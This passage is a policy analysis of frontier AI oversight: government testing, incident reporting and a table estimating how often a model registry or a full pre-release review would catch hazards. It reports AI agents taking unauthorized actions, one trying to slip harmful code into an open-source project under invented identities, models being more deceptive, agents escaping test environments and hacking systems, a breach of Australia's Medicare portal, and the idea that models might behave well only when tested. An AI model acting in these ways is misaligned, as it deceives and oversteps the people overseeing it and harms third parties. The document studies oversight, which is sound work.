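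AISI's most striking published result concerns Mythos 5 and came weeks after the model had gone to its first users. AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions in ten of 122 test runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, using invented identities to win over its maintainer. A human rejected the code.

AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how the model behaves for ordinary customers. In response, Anthropic admitted that its security controls and the model's behavior had both contributed, paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its monitoring. It later found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from about 80% with Mythos 5, but cautioned that the test doesn't predict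 real-world behavior.

This is the closest thing in the public record to a government tester finding dangerous behavior that a developer then reduced. The finding came too late to affect the release of Mythos 5, but it may have helped make Mythos 5.1 safer. The test also exposed a real software project to a hostile agent, a risk that reviews of mergers or chemical files don't carry.

### Hazards that no filing brought to light

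The strongest intervention of 2026 came from a developer, OpenAI, which had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after its own tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. The executive order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, so they would not be designed to find these problems.

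OpenAI deserves credit for stopping the release, but it applied a standard that it wrote and can change. A company with lower standards could have released a model with the same test results. No American law would have let officials block that release because of those results, although the Fable case suggests that they might have found a way.

Other hazards appeared before there was a release to review. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Most therefore happened before CAISI finished testing GPT-5.6, but it is not public whether American officials knew of them then. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access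 to the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans to investigate them.

A review that begins when a developer is ready to launch a model can't prevent this kind of accident. The developer would have to report while it is still training or testing the model, as Biden's revoked order required, or report the accident soon afterward.

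The Australian case shows how slow the second kind of report can be. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California requires serious safety incidents to be reported to a state office, so its rule may well not have applied to a breach with minor effects in Australia.

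At a panel on these failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said that voluntary company reports had proven insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious cases and more visibility into how companies use models internally. The Medicare delay supports the call for mandatory reporting, because the government would probably have learned sooner under even a weak duty to report.

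### How accurate companies' own reports are

Most of the AI duties now in force rely on developers to describe their own risks, and outsiders have seldom been able to check those descriptions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an independent review of the safety document Anthropic published with the two models, found that several of the document's strongest benchmark results were difficult to verify.

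METR learned more because Anthropic gave it access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the speed-up.

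The error concerned one of the hazards regulators most want to hear about early, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone expects. It also bears on Anthropic's rules, which set a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On November 10, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met that threshold. It said it based this judgment on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed.

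An official who had read only the August report would have underestimated the speed-up and found nothing in the report to reveal the mistake. But METR checked one report from one company, on a quantity that is hard to measure, so its finding doesn't show how often developers understate their risks. The problem could be worse than this example suggests, because a developer that lets outsiders examine its internal data is probably more candid than one that refuses. METR's readers also have to take part of the result on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

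## Estimating what registration of frontier AI models would catch

A registry of frontier models would consist mostly of documents that developers write about their own products, such as Anthropic's August risk report. The people who proposed registries know this and mostly don't claim that a registry would catch dangerous models.

### What a registry is for

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposed a national registry in July 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes its purpose as "legibility", meaning that a government must be able to see what it regulates. A developer would report how much computing power and data it used, where the data came from, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. It would not have to run any particular test or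 meet any standard, and the government would keep the entries confidential. The threshold was to be just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because officials' knowledge stopped there, and Hadfield did not claim that danger began at that point.

The proposal has one strong enforcement tool. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers have to check that a new worker may legally work. If the government suspended a registration, the model would quickly lose its paying customers, even if its developer was abroad. Hadfield gives the example of a developer that discloses a dangerous ability its rivals have not yet tested for. Officials could then suspend the rivals' models.

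McKernon and colleagues expect a registry to help officials track what the technology can do, identify which models a law applies to, write better rules later and build expertise. Their proposal leaves out licensing and mandatory standards because they consider AI safety tests too immature to enforce. Developers would mainly report information they already had, and would confirm or update it twice a year. McKernon and colleagues also warn that a leak could expose trade secrets or help someone build a dangerous model, and that developers would have reasons not to register unless they faced fines or lost sales.

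*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53, makes a similar case for disclosure. It argues that legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules and those who wait may leave the public exposed, so an early law should generate evidence for later ones. A registry could provide that evidence without stopping any dangerous models. So a low catch rate would not show that a registry had failed at its purpose, but it should worry a legislature that expects one to prevent dangerous releases.

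### Two objections

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's drug deadlines, and Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that approval works for drugs because of conditions that AI mostly lacks. A drug is a stable molecule, so results from thousands of patients can be combined. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to measure it. Regulators can see that trials are taking place, and a limited number of known firms run them.

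An AI model, by contrast, can change when someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data) or connects it to new tools. Testers also look mainly for dangers that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They add that enforcement is weak even for drugs. Five years after the FDA approved a set of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further.

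These problems don't make registration better than approval. Carpenter and Ezell note that registration and reporting rules share many of them, including how to define the regulated system and how to verify what developers report. Approval also leads firms to run more tests than they otherwise would, and firms have a reason to be honest because they will soon need approval for another product. A developer that only has to report existing results can shorten its report by testing less.

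Carpenter and Ezell think governments could learn enough from lighter rules to build stricter ones, as happened with drugs between 1906 and 1962. They concede this would be a poor plan if the worst harm came first and could not be reversed.

The other objection is that registries record the wrong thing. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. Their best example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly took far less than 10^26 operations to train. Much of its ability came from reinforcement learning and the time it spent working on each question. Caputo (2025) likewise warns that rules based on training compute will become less effective as developers rely less on ever-larger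 initial training runs.

Counting the operations is also difficult. A law has to settle whether to include the computing power a developer uses to generate training data with another model, or in a failed run that it restarts from an earlier point. Other dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a training method that a foreign government then steals, or set hundreds of small models to work as a team. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general AI research and development, which they think would be simpler to administer and need updating less often.

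### How well the precedents fit

*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), a systematic search, scored US agencies on five measures, including staff expertise, fines against large companies and how often their rules mention risk and uncertainty. EPA scored almost twice as high as the next agency, the Federal Reserve. The ranking was meant to suggest cases worth studying, and it doesn't measure how much harm an agency prevents. EPA's record on new chemicals is also the most useful one for judging hazards that a company hasn't tested for.

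AI would produce far fewer filings than any of the precedents. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected five to ten companies to matter, each with one or two frontier training runs a year. That means 5 to 20 filings a year, compared with about 2,000 reported mergers. Reviewers could spend months on each filing, so they should miss less of what it contains. But they would learn slowly whether their judgments were right. If one filing in 20 were harmful, a regulator would need 10 to 40 years to see ten harmful cases. By comparison, EPA checked its predictions for 144 chemicals in a single project.

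A model also keeps changing after its review. A chemical's toxicity stays the same, although people may find new uses for the chemical. Medical devices are a closer match, because companies modify them after clearance.

An AI model can cause harm before there is any product to review. Two companies can't use a merger to raise prices until it closes, but an AI agent can break into a computer while its developer is still testing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use, unlike a public release, doesn't produce signals that outsiders can observe. Regulators can't reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. The nearest precedent is GenX, which DuPont's plant released for decades as a byproduct that nobody had to report.

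Tests of AI models are worse than those for chemicals. A European laboratory that doses rats for 28 days follows an official method, whereas Hadfield describes current red-teaming as largely ad hoc. But an AI tester can run the actual product thousands of times, while a merger reviewer can only predict what the merged company will do. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that training might teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use, which could remove this advantage.

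Merging companies normally know whether they compete, so a reviewer's main problem is getting them to disclose it. An AI developer may not know what its model can do. The merger record is therefore a reasonable guide to how well registration would catch dangers the developer has found, while EPA's record on chemicals is a better guide for dangers the developer hasn't found.

### The estimate

The estimate compares two designs, both of which require American developers to file before publicly releasing a closed model above a computing threshold.

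- **Bare registry.** The developer reports what it already knows and can release the model as soon as it has registered. Officials can fine a company for not registering, but they can't delay a release or suspend a registration.
- **Full review.** The developer also gives government testers access to the model and its safeguards, and then has to wait. The agency must reach a decision, the model can't go on sale by default, and the agency can attach conditions.

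Every range in the table is a judgement. The low end of each catch rate is the product of the four lowest figures and the high end is the product of the four highest, so the true value is unlikely to be at either end. With test access, a filing "has the telling fact" if the government's tests would reveal the hazard.

| Hazard | Design | Filed | Has the telling fact | Noticed in time | Met with effective action | Catch rate |
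|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability the developer has measured | Registry | 90–100% | 60–90% | 40–80% | 5–30% | 1–22% |
| | Review | 90–100% | 75–95% | 80–95% | 60–90% | 32–81% |
| Dangerous ability nobody has measured | Registry | 90–100% | 0–10% | 10–40% | 5–30% | 0–1% |
| | Review | 90–100% | 15–50% | 60–90% | 60–90% | 5–41% |
| Safeguards that fail after release | Registry | 90–100% | 5–20% | 5–30% | 5–30% | 0–2% |
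| | Review | 90–100% | 10–40% | 60–90% | 60–90% | 3–32% |
| Harm during training or internal use | Registry | 0–10% | 10–40% | 40–80% | 5–30% | 0–1% |
| | Review | 0–10% | 20–50% | 60–90% | 60–90% | 0–4% |
| Models outside the rule | Either | 0% | | | | 0% |

#### Where the ranges come from

Frontier developers are few and well known, so nearly all of them would file. Late filings are rare even among mergers, although some missed filings are never discovered. But harm during training or internal use usually happens before a release filing. The 0–10% estimate is based on OpenAI's published cases of agents misbehaving, most of which occurred before the government had finished testing GPT-5.6.

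The ranges for the telling fact vary most between hazards. When a developer has measured a dangerous ability, the main risk is that it omits the result or plays it down, as METR found in Anthropic's August report. The range for this case is 60–90%, higher than the 31–68% of entries in European chemical files that held adequate data, because the developer already has the result.

For abilities that nobody has measured, the 15–50% comes from how often EPA's predictions identified harmful chemicals. EPA recognized 14% of the chemicals that were poisonous in a single dose and half of those that did moderate or worse harm in repeated doses. AI testers have the product itself, which EPA didn't, but their methods are much less developed.

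Weeks of testing on Fable 5 missed a safeguard bypass that Amazon's researchers soon found. But testing catches some safeguard flaws, since Anthropic has credited government testers with earlier improvements to its defenses.

With registration alone, officials might receive an alarming entry on the day of release, and a twice-yearly update about a broken safeguard could arrive months late. A developer must wait for a full review to finish before releasing a model, so even a slow reviewer can still act in time.

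Two precedents set the ends of the range for effective action under a full review. Courts left standing 14 of the 23 bars that EPA placed on new chemicals (61%), and the FTC forced a sale in close to 90% of the reported dialysis mergers that would have produced a highly concentrated market. The range for the registry is 5–30% because officials held back two companies' models in June 2026 without any licensing law, though by means that may not work again.

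#### Models that nobody has to file

The last row is zero by definition because it covers models outside the rule, which never reach a reviewer. These are open models, foreign models and models below the threshold, as o1-mini would have been. Open models are especially hard to regulate because, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes, once the weights are public there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

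How much the row matters depends on how far these models trail the ones developers must file. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) reports that leading Chinese systems were about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models in mid-2026. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a model in which the advantage of the very largest systems shrinks over time, which would make restrictions on computing power less and less useful. A reviewer who finds a dangerous ability in an American model may still give defenders a few months to prepare before an open model has it. The formula doesn't count this warning time, although it may be one of the main benefits of testing.

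Nobody knows how harmful cases divide among the five rows. If they were spread evenly, the registry would catch 0–5% of all harmful cases and the review 8–32%. About half of dialysis mergers fell below the filing threshold. If half of all harmful cases likewise came from models outside the rule, and the rest were spread evenly over the other four rows, the review would catch 5–20%.

#### Which share matters most

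The shares multiply, so improving the smallest one helps most. For an ability that the developer has already measured, the registry's weakest step is action by officials. Giving officials the review's powers, while keeping the registry's form and timing, would raise the catch rate from 1–22% to 13–65%. Better reporting without those powers would raise it only to 1–23%.

For an ability that nobody has measured, new powers alone would raise the registry's catch rate only to 0–4%, because officials would have nothing to act on. Testing is the weak step in the full review. If better tests revealed 50–80% of such abilities instead of 15–50%, the review's catch rate would rise from 5–41% to 16–65%. Neither better tests nor stronger powers would do much about harm during internal use as long as the filing is due only at release.

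The estimate also leaves out the harm from false alarms. A review that held up 20 models a year for a month each would mostly delay harmless products, including tools that defenders need. The estimate omits deterrence as well, which would probably strengthen the case for review, since a developer that expects government testers has a reason to find problems before they do.

### Design choices

#### Training, internal use or release

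Belfield would start by requiring notice of large training runs. As models became more dangerous, developers would have to submit a risk assessment before training, and eventually they might need permission. Belfield argues that this adds little work, because a company plans such an expensive run carefully anyway. *Certified Safe* proposes a stricter version, in which the regulator authorizes training based on forecasts and security plans and then monitors the run. But a regulator cannot test a model before it is trained, and forecasts of a model's abilities based on computing power are less reliable than they used to be.

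A requirement to file at release is the easiest to enforce, because a company can't hide a product it is selling. But a filing at release comes too late for hazards that appear inside the company. Requiring the filing at the start of significant internal use might raise the share of cases filed in time from 0–10% to 50–80%, which would raise the review's catch rate for these hazards from 0–4% to 4–32%. This is the largest gain available from changing when companies file.

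*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests what such a filing could contain: the model's capabilities, how the company uses it, what safety measures are in place and who is responsible for them. There are two serious objections. The filings would describe a company's most valuable unreleased work, so a leak would do it real harm. Developers also try out many versions of a model, and a rule that counted every trial as internal use would produce more filings than officials could handle. A workable rule might require a filing when a model in use outside the team testing it first gets access to the company's own code, its research systems or the internet.

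A short notice before training and a full review before significant internal use would fit the estimate best. These would still miss agents that escape during training or testing. Catching those would require containment rules and prompt incident reports. Officials would also need a way to tell whether a company had failed to report a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying reported computing power or detecting undisclosed runs. Belfield suggests that large data centers could send auditors anonymized reports of how their chips are used.

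#### The model or the developer

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, defends computing power as a trigger, noting that it is fairly easy to define and verify and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts these advantages but advises against using computing power alone. It also opposes general thresholds based on developer size, because small companies can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did.

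A spending threshold would miss a developer like DeepSeek, and a computing threshold would miss a model like o1-mini. A law could cover every general-purpose model from a company that spends more than a set amount, and let the regulator designate other models, as the European Commission can. Large developers could not then avoid registration by keeping a model's training just under a computing threshold. A small developer could still go unnoticed until its model attracted attention.

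A law could also define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so the threshold rises as models improve. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Either definition would track danger better than computing power does, but someone would have to test a model to know whether the law applied to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules triggered by dangerous properties will give developers a reason not to look for them. General benchmarks carry less of that risk, because developers want to publish high scores.

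#### Renewed notice after a change

McKernon and colleagues' twice-yearly update would take little effort and keep a register reasonably current, but it would do little for safeguards, since a bypass can spread in days. If developers had to report any serious bypass promptly, and the agency could then reopen its decision, the key information might reach officials in 40–80% of cases instead of 10–40%. Some reports would arrive after damage had been done. If 40–80% arrived in time, the review would catch 9–58% of failed safeguards, up from 3–32%.

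The argument against renewed notice is that developers update models often, and reviewing each update would delay fixes as well as risky changes. The FDA lets device makers decide which changes need a new filing, which keeps the workload down but relies on each company's judgment of its own product. A fixed list of events that require new notice would leave companies less discretion. It could include new tools that let a model act on other computers, a large gain on a specified test of dangerous abilities, and a bypass above a certain severity. The scale that Anthropic began drafting with other companies after the June order could be used to set that severity threshold.

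#### Comparison with earlier models

Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves work. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer group related models into a family and keep full entries only for the most capable, so reviewers could concentrate on what had changed.

Making this the legal test would invite the predicate creep seen with the 510(k). A fixed standard would avoid that, but fixed tests of AI go out of date quickly. *Certified Safe* gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25% and human experts score about 90%. The best models did little better than guessing before 2020 and matched the experts by 2024.

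Regulators would do better to use earlier models to decide where to look and a fixed limit to decide whether to act. The limit should describe an outcome, such as how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon compared with existing tools, and the regulator can replace the tests as they become too easy for new models. The set of existing tools also has to be fixed, because if it includes last year's AI models, the limit will drift just as predicates do.

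#### Publishing outcomes

Hadfield would keep registry entries confidential, which is sensible for most of their contents. Descriptions of unpatched weaknesses would help attackers, and details of training methods would help competitors. Secrecy about outcomes is much harder to defend. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the Trump administration is "regularly preventing" frontier releases on unspecified criteria. Only two cases are public, so outsiders can't tell whether the administration blocks releases regularly or has done so only twice.

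Voluntary testing also makes gaps in the record hard to interpret, because the testers may have found nothing or may never have seen the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to Britain's AI Security Institute.

Some months after each decision, an agency could publish the filing date, the result, the kind of hazard and any conditions. EPA and the merger agencies already publish most of this. Officials may worry that a public list would pressure them to approve quickly or to look strict, and with as few as five filings a year, outsiders could easily guess which company a case concerned. But the agency could compare the list, which would run to perhaps one page a year, with later incidents, including those involving models it had cleared, to see whether the ranges in the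 table are roughly right.
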